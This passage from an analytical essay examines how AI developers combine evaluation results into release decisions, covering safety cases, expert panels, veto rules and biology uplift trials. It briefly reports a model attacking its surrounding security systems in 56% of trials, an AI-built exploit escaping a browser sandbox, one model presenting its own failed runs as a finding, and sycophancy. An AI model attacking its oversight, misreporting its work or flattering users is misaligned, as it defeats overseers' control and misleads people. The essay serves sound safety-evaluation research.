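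If the claims aren't independent, the answer could be anywhere from 40%, if no two can fail together, to 90%, if they can only fail together. A reader can't tell from six words which figure is closer to the truth.

However, the model may be harmless even if one claim in the argument is false, so the 53% is not the probability that the model is safe. Some risks also arise only if two claims are both false. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 5% chance of existing and a 60% chance of being mitigated if it does. The chance that it exists and goes unmitigated is then 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. The other kinds of misalignment would add to the total risk, so an expert has to know which probabilities to multiply and which to add.

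People also disagree about what words for probability mean. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the group, had meant a probability of about 65%. He then found that colleagues who had agreed to the phrase had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

US intelligence agencies now attach ranges to such words. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. If Anthropic used "very unlikely" in that sense in Claim 3, and "somewhat likely" in Claim 6 meant the same as "likely", the chance of unmitigated pervasive misalignment would be between 1% and 9%. Anthropic may well have a much smaller probability in mind. Rough numbers beside the words would make the intended probability clear, and experts who disliked the combined figure would have to explain which claim they wanted to change.

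### Safety cases

An argument of this kind can become a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer starts with a main claim, for example that a model with certain safeguards will not significantly help novices make biological weapons, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

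A developer might argue either that the model lacks the skill needed to cause harm or that its safeguards would stop people from using that skill. A high score on a troubleshooting test would weaken the first argument, and the second would then need stronger evidence. A test's importance therefore depends on the argument, whereas a weighted sum gives the test the same weight in every case. But the argument doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what is unacceptable.

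OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September 2026. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its initial guidelines apply to training and cover technical safeguards, how staff run training, and investigations of incidents in which models misbehave. The same approach could also support a release decision.

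Safety cases have also failed in established industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. An AI developer that wants to release a model is similarly tempted to start from the conclusion that the model is safe. Outside reviewers who can reject the safety case are probably the best protection against this.

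### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI judged Astra's cybersecurity abilities in two stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced that, based on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened security without waiting for a final answer.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's description of the model closely follows the condition about unknown flaws, the first of the framework's two alternative conditions.

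The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led assessments. On the new V8 test, Astra ran code of its choice on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. Experts also tested it on a browser and an operating system, both with strong defences. In the browser, Astra built an attack that began when someone opened a web file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

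OpenAI introduced its conclusion with the words "all together" and stated no rule for combining these results, such as weights, a pass mark or a minimum number of successful attacks. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described full attacks on only one browser and one operating system. Its experts had to judge whether success on two hard targets implied success on many others. That inference seems fair, although a stricter panel might have asked for tests on more targets.

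A sensible formula would probably have given the same answer, because all the published evidence supported the same conclusion. The experts contributed most by replacing a suspect benchmark and choosing realistic targets. Dawes would also have left those tasks to experts, so the case is weak evidence that experts combine results better than a formula does.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also turned the Hugging Face break-in into a new test of whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI judged the protections sufficient but did not state what refusal rate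 would have been too low.

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced two delays in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Some news reports treated them as one delay, but the company had different reasons for each.

Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful use. Amodei wrote that the company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

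Separately, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights (here, the numbers that make up the model) and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted this delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic could extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

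The release pause therefore seems to have come from both an evaluation and a wider judgement. Anthropic assessed its classifiers and found them inadequate by its own view of what stronger models need. Amodei's explanation mentions no dangerous-capability score and no pass mark for the classifiers. The training delay was a precaution rather than a response to any particular result.

The pause shows an advantage of expert judgement, which is that experts can raise the standard as models improve. A filter that misses 1 harmful request in 100 might be adequate for a model that gives attackers modest help, but not for one that can attack well-defended systems on its own. A fixed cut-off would stay the same unless someone had linked it to capability. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic should end the pause, or whether it has ended it too early.

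### Keeping reviewers independent

Expert judgement can be disciplined without a formula for the final decision. The cheapest way is to have reviewers write down their ratings before they talk to one another. If each of n reviewers has a typical error of s, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose five reviewers estimate how many percentage points a model would add to novices' success rate, and each is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 4.5. If hearing a senior colleague's opinion first gives their errors a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by about 9.2, barely better than a single reviewer's estimate.

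In the Delphi method, which SaferAI used for its cyberattack models, experts give and revise their estimates anonymously, so they can learn from one another with less pressure to conform. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the range narrowed sharply over five rounds.

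Experts can agree and still be wrong. But in the research Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed in 1999, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and the same in two.

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Decision-makers choose a short list of questions in advance and assess each one separately, using evidence specific to it. They make no overall judgement until every assessment is complete. This makes it harder for an early impression to influence the rest of the evaluation.

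The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers rated recruits on six traits, one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an intuitive overall rating. The overall rating predicted soldiers' performance about as well as the sum of the six trait ratings, and both did better than the army's earlier interviews. This is encouraging for the protocol, but recruits are far more numerous and familiar than frontier AI models.

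The protocol would be useful for model B, which scored 4 in the novice trial. One reviewer would assess the trial without seeing the other scores, checking how many people took part and whether any had laboratory training. The panel could disregard the 4 if most of the successful "novices" turned out to be trained technicians, or hold the model back despite its other results if the trial was sound. A formula that used only the five scores would give the same answer in both cases.

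### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Reviewers may differ in skill, so a developer could give the more skilled ones more influence. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to do this by asking experts questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, above the high value 5% of the time, and in each of the two ranges between them 45% of the time.

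With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have about one answer fall below the range, nine in each middle part and one above. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a calibration score of about 0.62, where 1 is the maximum. An overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 gets about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how precise the expert's ranges are, because very wide ranges would be easy to get right but useless. The result determines the expert's weight. Experts with very poor calibration can get no weight, so one or two people may end up with nearly all the influence.

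How often this beats equal weighting depends on how researchers test it. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two methods across 33 studies. Cooke's weights won in 32 studies when the same questions were used to set and test them, and in 26 when 80% of the questions were used to set them and the rest to test them. Equal weights were better calibrated on the new questions, but Cooke's weights gave much more precise estimates and so won on the combined measure. The evidence favours Cooke's method, though part of its apparent advantage came from overfitting, and Cooke, who invented it, helped to run the comparison.

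An AI developer could create suitable questions with little extra work by asking reviewers to predict the results of tests it is about to run on a new model. It would learn within weeks who understood the model best and who was overconfident. But a reviewer who predicts benchmark scores or novice trials well could still be poor at judging the chance of a catastrophe, for which there are no comparable questions with known answers.

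## When one bad result should block release, and where to set the cut

Anyone who combines test results has to decide whether a good result on one test can make up for a bad result on another. This choice is explicit in a formula, but an expert panel may make it without noticing. For model B, the question is whether four ordinary results should offset one extreme result. The answer depends on what the tests measure and how the harm would happen.

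### The main rules

Let z₁ to zₙ be standardised scores, where a higher score means a more dangerous model, and let c be a cut-off. Each test can also have its own cut-off, cᵢ. In the product rule, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the events that must all happen for harm to occur.

| Rule | Hold the model if |
|---|---|
| Sum | w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ > c |
| Maximum | the largest of z₁, …, zₙ > c |
| Veto | zᵢ > cᵢ on at least one test |
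| k of n | zᵢ > cᵢ on at least k of the n tests |
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ > c |
| Veto, then sum | any test exceeds its own limit, or the weighted sum exceeds c |

If every test has the same cut-off, the veto and maximum rules give the same decisions. A veto is also a k-of-n rule with k = 1. The product rule needs probabilities because standardised scores can be zero or negative. For example, multiplying model B's five scores gives zero, so its 4 in the novice trial would have no effect on the result.

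### Several noisy measures of one skill

Adding up scores works well when several imperfect tests measure the same thing. For example, averaging five tests of laboratory troubleshooting cuts the typical error by more than half if their errors are independent. A model that gets an alarmingly high score on one test and ordinary scores on the other four was probably lucky on the first, so letting the other four offset it makes the estimate more accurate.

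The maximum rule uses only the highest score, which may be high by chance. If a model has no unusual ability and its scores vary only by chance, the highest of five independent scores will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 about 1.9. Adding tests under this rule therefore makes a model look more dangerous, even if the model has not changed.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, compared average and worst-case safety scores for 18 models on 19 public benchmarks. They reworded each question in four ways and also placed it in a simulated work setting. Their public dashboard can either average a model's scores over these five versions or count only the lowest score for each question. Switching from the average to the lowest score reduced the models' results by 14 to 37 points out of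 100.

Part of that drop reflects a real danger, because someone seeking harmful help can keep rephrasing a request and needs to succeed only once. But the lowest of five noisy scores will be below their average even if the wording makes no difference. Some rewrites were also faulty, since only 83% of those sampled in a blind check preserved the original harm. If faults were independent and equally likely in every rewrite, about 61% of questions would have at least one faulty version (1 − 0.83⁵), and a worst-case rule could pick that version.

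### Separate routes to catastrophe

Adding scores from different areas of risk is much harder to defend. Being bad at hacking doesn't make a model less able to help someone make a biological weapon. But a model that scores 3 in biology and −3 in hacking has an average of 0, the same as a model that is ordinary in both.

A low probability of one harm can't offset a high probability of another, because probabilities can't be negative. If a model has a 5% chance of causing a biological catastrophe and an independent 0.1% chance of causing a cyber catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 5.1%. Removing the cyber risk would only reduce this to 5%. A developer that adds up probabilities or expected deaths will therefore still see one very large risk, which averaging test scores can hide.

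Rankings can also depend on the rule for combining scores. The overall scores that Emmerson and colleagues publish for each developer match the plain average of its scores in four areas of risk. xAI gets 59.6 and Z.ai gets 59.3, so xAI looks slightly safer. Both do worst on harmful manipulation, where xAI gets 41.4 and Z.ai gets 48.1, so ranking them by their worst area puts Z.ai clearly ahead.

Engineers sometimes allow one risk to offset another. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on risk assessment, IEC (2019), describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk from one source may rise if risks from other sources fall by at least as much. *Risk acceptance criteria*, by Haugen and Rausand, summarises a similar French rule for transport systems. A new system must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing one, but particular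 risks can be higher. For example, a new metro line could have more platform accidents if it had correspondingly fewer collisions.

An AI developer could argue in the same way that a model's help in repairing software prevents more deaths than its knowledge of biology will cause. This argument is legitimate in principle, since the model would be preventing harm rather than just scoring well on another test. But the developer would need credible estimates of both effects in a common unit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the harms from frontier AI range from deaths to violations of rights, which may seem impossible to compare. They also warn that if developers keep judging risk relative to a shifting baseline, such as their rivals' latest models, total risk could grow without anyone noticing.

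An overall total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Haugen and Rausand distinguish between reducing risk as efficiently as possible for society as a whole and ensuring that no one faces more than a certain level of risk. A sum suits the first aim and a veto suits the second. The British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" combines them. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable. Below it, operators still have to consider whether further reductions are worth the cost, until the risk is low enough to be broadly acceptable.

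Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall. For catastrophic risks, a veto seems the right default. If one risk already exceeds the limit for the total, low risks elsewhere can't bring the total back under it. A developer that wants an exception should have to show that the model prevents at least as much harm as it adds.

### Harm that needs several things at once

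Some harms occur only if a model is capable of causing them, tries to cause them or gets a request to help, and gets past its safeguards. The probability of harm is then a product:

chance that the model is capable × chance of an attempt if it is × chance that safeguards fail if there is one

Take two invented models. For model C, the three chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. For model D, each is 0.3.

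| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.41 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.0045 | 0.027 |

Model D is six times as likely as model C to cause harm, even though model C looks more dangerous if the developer adds the numbers. Good safeguards can offset high capability here because an attack needs both a capable model and a failure of the safeguards. A veto based on capability alone would hold back model C needlessly.

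The product is very sensitive to errors in its smallest number. If model C's safeguards really fail 10% of the time rather than 1%, its risk is ten times higher, at 4.5%. The developer also has to estimate how often safeguards fail against a model as capable as C, because a failure rate measured on weaker models could be far too low.

It matters what the developer multiplies, too. The dashboard from Emmerson and colleagues combines a safety score s with a general capability score c, both out of 100, using

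s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where the user chooses w and a higher result means a safer model. With w = 0.5, a model with s = 50 and c = 50 gets 50. A well-behaved, powerful model with s = 90 and c = 90 gets only 30, and so does a badly behaved, weak model with s = 10 and c = 10. Suppose instead that (100 − s)/100 is the chance that a model misbehaves and c/100 is the chance that it can do harm. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.25 for the middling model and 0.09 for each of the others, so the model that looked safest is now the most dangerous.

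The two multiplication formulas rest on different assumptions about harm. The dashboard's formula makes a model look unsafe if it is either badly behaved or highly capable, which is closer to a veto. Multiplying the chance of misbehaviour by the chance of high capability gives a high risk only if both are high.

### False alarms

The main cost of vetoes is that they produce more false alarms as the number of tests grows. If a safe model has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of 20 independent tests, the chance that it fails at least one is

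1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A developer that let any single test block release would hold back 64% of its safe models if the tests were independent. Correlated tests tend to raise false alarms on the same models, so fewer safe models fail. If the scores are normally distributed and every pair correlates at 0.5, the figure is about 34%, which is still very high.

The developer could raise each cut-off from 1.64 to 2.80 standard deviations. Each test would then wrongly fail only about 0.26% of safe models, and about 5% of safe models would fail at least one of the 20 independent tests. But if a dangerous model scores 2.5 on average on one test, with a standard deviation of 1, its chance of failing that test falls from 80% to 38%.

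Requiring several failures before blocking release also blocks fewer safe models. With the original cut-offs, 26% of safe models would fail at least two of the 20 independent tests and 8% would fail at least three. This rule is sensible if the tests all measure the same skill, but poor if each covers a different route to catastrophe, because a model could be extremely dangerous in one area and pass everywhere else.

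Repeating a failed test is often better. If a model is held back only when it fails the same test twice, and the errors on the two attempts are independent, each test wrongly stops 0.25% of safe models. The share of safe models stopped by at least one test falls from 64% to about 5%. A dangerous model with a 90% chance of failing each attempt still has an 81% chance of failing both. Repetition won't fix a badly designed test, because the same flaw will affect both attempts.

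These calculations favour giving a veto to only a few tests, each of which is reliable and measures something that could be disastrous on its own. A developer can average the other tests within each area of risk.

### Model A and model B under each rule

The table applies four rules to the two models from the earlier example. It also shows the share of safe models that each rule would hold back, assuming their scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

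| Hold the model if | Model A | Model B | Safe models held, independent tests | Safe models held, correlations of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its average is above 0.9 | Hold | Release | 2% | 12% |
| any score is above 3 | Release | Hold | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| at least three scores are 1 or more | Hold | Release | 3% | 11% |
| its average is above 0.9 or any score is above 3 | Hold | Hold | 3% | 12% |

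Adding the veto to the average rule holds back model B and increases needless holds by less than one percentage point. The increase is small here because there are only five tests and the veto's cut-off is far above the scores of most safe models.

The case for holding back model A is weaker. About 1% of safe models would have an average of 1 or more if the tests are independent, but about 10% would if the tests correlate at 0.5. To reduce needless holds to about 2% in the correlated case, the developer would have to raise the cut-off for the average from 0.9 to about 1.6, and model A would then pass. The right cut-off for an average therefore depends on how strongly the tests correlate, which the developer can estimate from earlier models' scores.

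Model B's score of 4 looks far more unusual. If scores are normally distributed, a safe model would score that high on a given test about once in 30,000 tries. But real trials can go wrong in ways this assumption doesn't cover, so a veto at 3 should stop the release while the developer checks the trial and, if possible, repeats it.

### Where to set the cut-off

How cautious a rule should be depends on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that releasing a model would cause serious harm, R the cost of a wrongful release and H the cost of a needless hold. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × R. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H. The developer should hold the model if

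p × R > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + R)

If a wrongful release would be 99 times as bad as a needless hold, the developer should hold the model whenever the probability of serious harm is above 1%. If it would be nine times as bad, the limit is 10%.

Most holds can therefore be needless and still be worth making. If 2% of new models are dangerous, and a set of tests flags 90% of the dangerous models and 12% of the safe ones, then only about 13% of the flagged models are dangerous and about 87% of holds are needless. But if the limit for release is a 1% chance of danger, 13% is far above it, so holding the flagged models is right. Releasing the models that pass is also right, because only about 0.2% of them are dangerous.

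R and H also depend on whose losses are counted. A developer loses revenue when it holds back a model, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose R is really 99 times H, but the developer expects to bear only a tenth of R. It would then treat R as 9.9 times H and release models with up to a 9% chance of causing serious harm. This is a strong reason for outsiders to have a say in the cut-off. IEC advises organisations to decide how they will trade off competing objectives, and to record and share that decision. A developer could follow this advice by publishing its ratio of R to H before testing begins.

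The formula includes the costs of errors. Remus and Jenicke had objected that the correlations Dawes relied on ignore these costs, such as the cost of confusing neurotic and psychotic patients. Dawes replied that most choices need only a ranking. He also called their objection an argument from a vacuum, because they hadn't specified any costs or given any reason to think that clinicians would beat a formula once someone did.

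Dawes was right that experts aren't preferable just because one kind of mistake is worse than the other, since an expert panel needs a cut-off as much as a formula does. But correlations can't determine where to set the cut-off, because they stay the same wherever it is set. In the example with correlated tests, raising the cut-off for the average from 0.9 to 1.5 wouldn't change the correlation between the average and harm, but it would reduce needless holds from 12% to about 3% and let through more of the dangerous models.

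### Rules for combining AI risks

Frameworks for assessing AI systems differ on whether risks can offset one another. *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz et al., 2024) compared twelve frameworks, which mostly cover AI applications in general rather than frontier models. Only four had a specific numerical rule for combining risks. Two took the highest risk score, one averaged the scores, and one added some scores and subtracted others.

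None of the four adjusted its weights to the AI system's purpose. Schmitz and colleagues describe how a weighted sum could do this. The people responsible for a chatbot might give a lot of weight to reliability and bias and little to transparency, so poor transparency would add less to the overall risk. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that experts set standard weights for particular uses. That would be difficult for a frontier model, which people can use for almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is little research on whether such methods work for frontier AI.

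NVIDIA's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), rates a model from 1 to 5 on several criteria and takes the highest rating as the model's risk score. Elsewhere the framework defines risk as likelihood × severity × observability. Multiplying such ratings can mislead, and IEC generally advises against arithmetic on scales that only rank things. A hazard with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5 would get 5, less than the 6 for a hazard with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2, even though a severity of 5 might mean a million deaths and a severity of 2 might mean ten. Taking the highest rating avoids this problem, provided that a 4 means roughly the same level of danger on every criterion.

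Several proposals for ordinary business software combine vetoes with other rules. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) gives each AI agent an overall readiness score but blocks the release of any agent with a critical safety failure or another serious defect. The veto is meant to keep the overall score from "averaging away a non negotiable defect".

A separate limit for each area stops good results in one area from offsetting poor results in another, but within an area, a pass on a trivial question can still offset a failure on a vital one. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), for example, requires an application to pass at least 95% of its safety tests. With 100 tests, an application could fail five that all concern the same severe harm and still meet the limit.

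*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed system, which an IT consulting firm uses to check software that answers questions from a company's own documents. Each test is set to "block", "review" or "observe". If a "block" test fails, the new version can't go ahead. If a "review" test fails, a person has to look at it. "Observe" tests appear in the report but don't affect the decision. Some failures, such as leaking personal data, always block release, even if someone has set the test to "observe" by mistake. Missing evidence never counts as a pass.

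A single blocked case stops the whole version, so false alarms could be common. With 200 cases and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each, a good version would be stopped 18% of the time. The system limits this problem by letting a test block a release only after the test itself has been checked. When another AI model grades the answers, Zeloni and colleagues require a comparison with human grades, with at least 100 cases for a serious check. Their own results show the need for this comparison, since one cheap grader detected unsupported answers only slightly better than chance, although its output was always in the correct format.

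The system also estimates the probability that a new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. By default, it blocks the version if this probability is at least 80% and flags it for review if the probability is at least 50%. In simulations where the new version was worse, the system passed it 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a simpler gate.

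Those defaults are too lenient for a frontier model. If a review reliably catches a bad version, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a problem is greater than the cost of the review divided by the harm the problem would cause. A cut-off of 50% therefore treats releasing a bad version as only twice as bad as having to do a review. Users of the system can change the cut-off, and a developer worried about catastrophic misuse would need to set it far lower.

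## Whether there are outcomes from which weights can be learned

A developer needs outcomes to learn weights by regression, but no released model is known to have caused harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework covers. A developer who wants to learn weights therefore has to predict some other outcome and show that it is connected with catastrophe.

### How much data regression would need

Under Dawes's rule of up to 20 cases per test, a developer with 30 tests needs up to 600 past models with known outcomes. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index covers about 300 models, but it measures only general capability. Emmerson and colleagues ran 18 models on the same 19 safety benchmarks. If a leading developer releases five to ten significant models a year and a set of tests saturates after one to three years, the developer will have 5 to 30 models that took the same tests.

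With so few models, regression finds patterns that aren't there. If m tests have nothing to do with an outcome, a regression on n models will still explain m/(n − 1) of the variation on average. With 18 models, five unrelated tests would appear to explain 5/17, or 29%. With 19 tests and 18 models, regression could fit any outcome perfectly.

Models from one developer also resemble one another, so each new one adds less information than a new patient or student would. Suppose 30 models come from six families of five, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.8. The 30 models then give only about as much information about the average outcome as seven independent models would.

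Having too few catastrophes to learn from is a bigger problem than having too few models. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have about ten cases where it happens for each predictor. Learning weights for 30 tests would therefore require about 300 catastrophes. If one in 50 released models caused a catastrophe, that would take about 15,000 releases.

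A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If 100 released models have caused no catastrophe, the true rate could still be 3% per model, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A developer that accepts at most a 1% chance of serious harm per model would need about 300 comparable models with no serious harm to be equally confident of meeting that limit.

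### Novices in the laboratory

The best-measured proxy for a biological catastrophe is whether AI helps untrained people do the laboratory work that could lead to one. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

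The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate was therefore 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95% interval of very roughly 9 points lower to 6 points higher. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on completion, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a small benefit from none.

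The AI group appeared to make more partial progress. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the other group's (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this pooled analysis after they saw how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

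Benchmarks had suggested a much larger effect. A researcher on the trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that o3, one of the models participants could use, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the same generation on work done at a computer. Ten participants without a science or engineering background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 with technical backgrounds typically did one long coding task each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

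| What the researchers measured | Result for mid-2025 models |
|---|---|
| o3 answering virology questions alone | Better than 94% of experts |
| Novices answering biology questions and coding | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Novices on a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times the success rate with AI, possibly no effect |
| Novices completing the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

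The measured benefit of AI shrinks as the measure gets closer to the harm. Active Site chose models that scored well on biology benchmarks, so its trial had no low-scoring models for comparison, and the results don't settle whether virology benchmarks deserve little weight. Participants could also switch freely between models. For learning weights, the 153 participants amount to roughly one data point about one generation of models. Estimating a benchmark's weight would require similar trials of weaker and stronger models.

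### Why the trial and the benchmarks disagreed

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a chatbot can't pass on. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause in the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task.

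Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces, which they could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

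This matters for weights because it shows which step people failed at. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. That is probably too high, since people who chose the wrong DNA may also have been worse in the laboratory. Still, the estimate is a good reason to give real weight to a test of whether a model can choose the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so the 2025 result may understate what current models would do.

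The trial was also too small for the outcome it measured. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Developers' trials have mostly assessed written plans. Anthropic's tests of whether Claude helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons contributed to its decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In a later trial, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Developers and others have run few laboratory trials, and Hong and colleagues report that most earlier ones had ten participants or fewer.

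### From trial results to catastrophe

Better trials would still not show how much gains in laboratory skill raise the risk of severe harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to estimate this. They predicted that if a future version of Active Site's trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, human-caused outbreaks would be twice as likely. If the same curve held for smaller effects, making novices 1.42 times as successful would make outbreaks about 16% more likely.

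A developer could put that estimate into a causal model, but it needs a wide margin of error. Nobody can check it against a series of real outbreaks, and the people who made it misjudged the trial's result, which was due within months. A companion survey had asked these experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) to predict that result. They expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish, which was several times too high for the AI group and wrong about the gap between the groups.

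METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark results still mean what developers think they do. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, during which developers launched four frontier models. METR considers staff a bigger obstacle than cost, since creating LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, cost more than the trial, at an estimated $2.9 million.

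If each trial produced a separate result for five models, a developer with five cheap tests would have 100 cases after ten years, and by then it would have replaced most of the tests. The trials would be much more useful for checking a few large assumptions, such as whether people fail at planning or at laboratory work, than for estimating a full set of weights.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

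Outside biology, Epoch AI has compared models' scores on its capability index with how well they do its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI grades the output against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements, although GPT-6 Astra scored three points higher on the index.

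The November round produced a much larger mismatch. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points fewer than Fable 5.2. An index that merges dozens of benchmarks can therefore miss a large difference between two models at real tasks. The comparison used only a handful of tasks, so the gap might be smaller on another set. None of the tasks involved dangerous work, so the gap is not an estimate of how badly safety tests predict harm.

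None of the six models met the employee standard on any task in November. If acceptable work were the only outcome, every model would have scored zero, leaving no variation for a regression to explain. Epoch AI got usable differences by giving partial credit, as Active Site did by tracking steps. But some requirements are much easier than others, so unusable work can still earn partial credit. That could happen with work like GPT-6 Astra's on one October task, where it set a text limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

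### What happens after release

Release should be the best source of outcomes, since millions of people use the models, and some failures appear quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. Offline tests and small user trials had looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used for the release decision tracked sycophancy, so better weights would not have helped.

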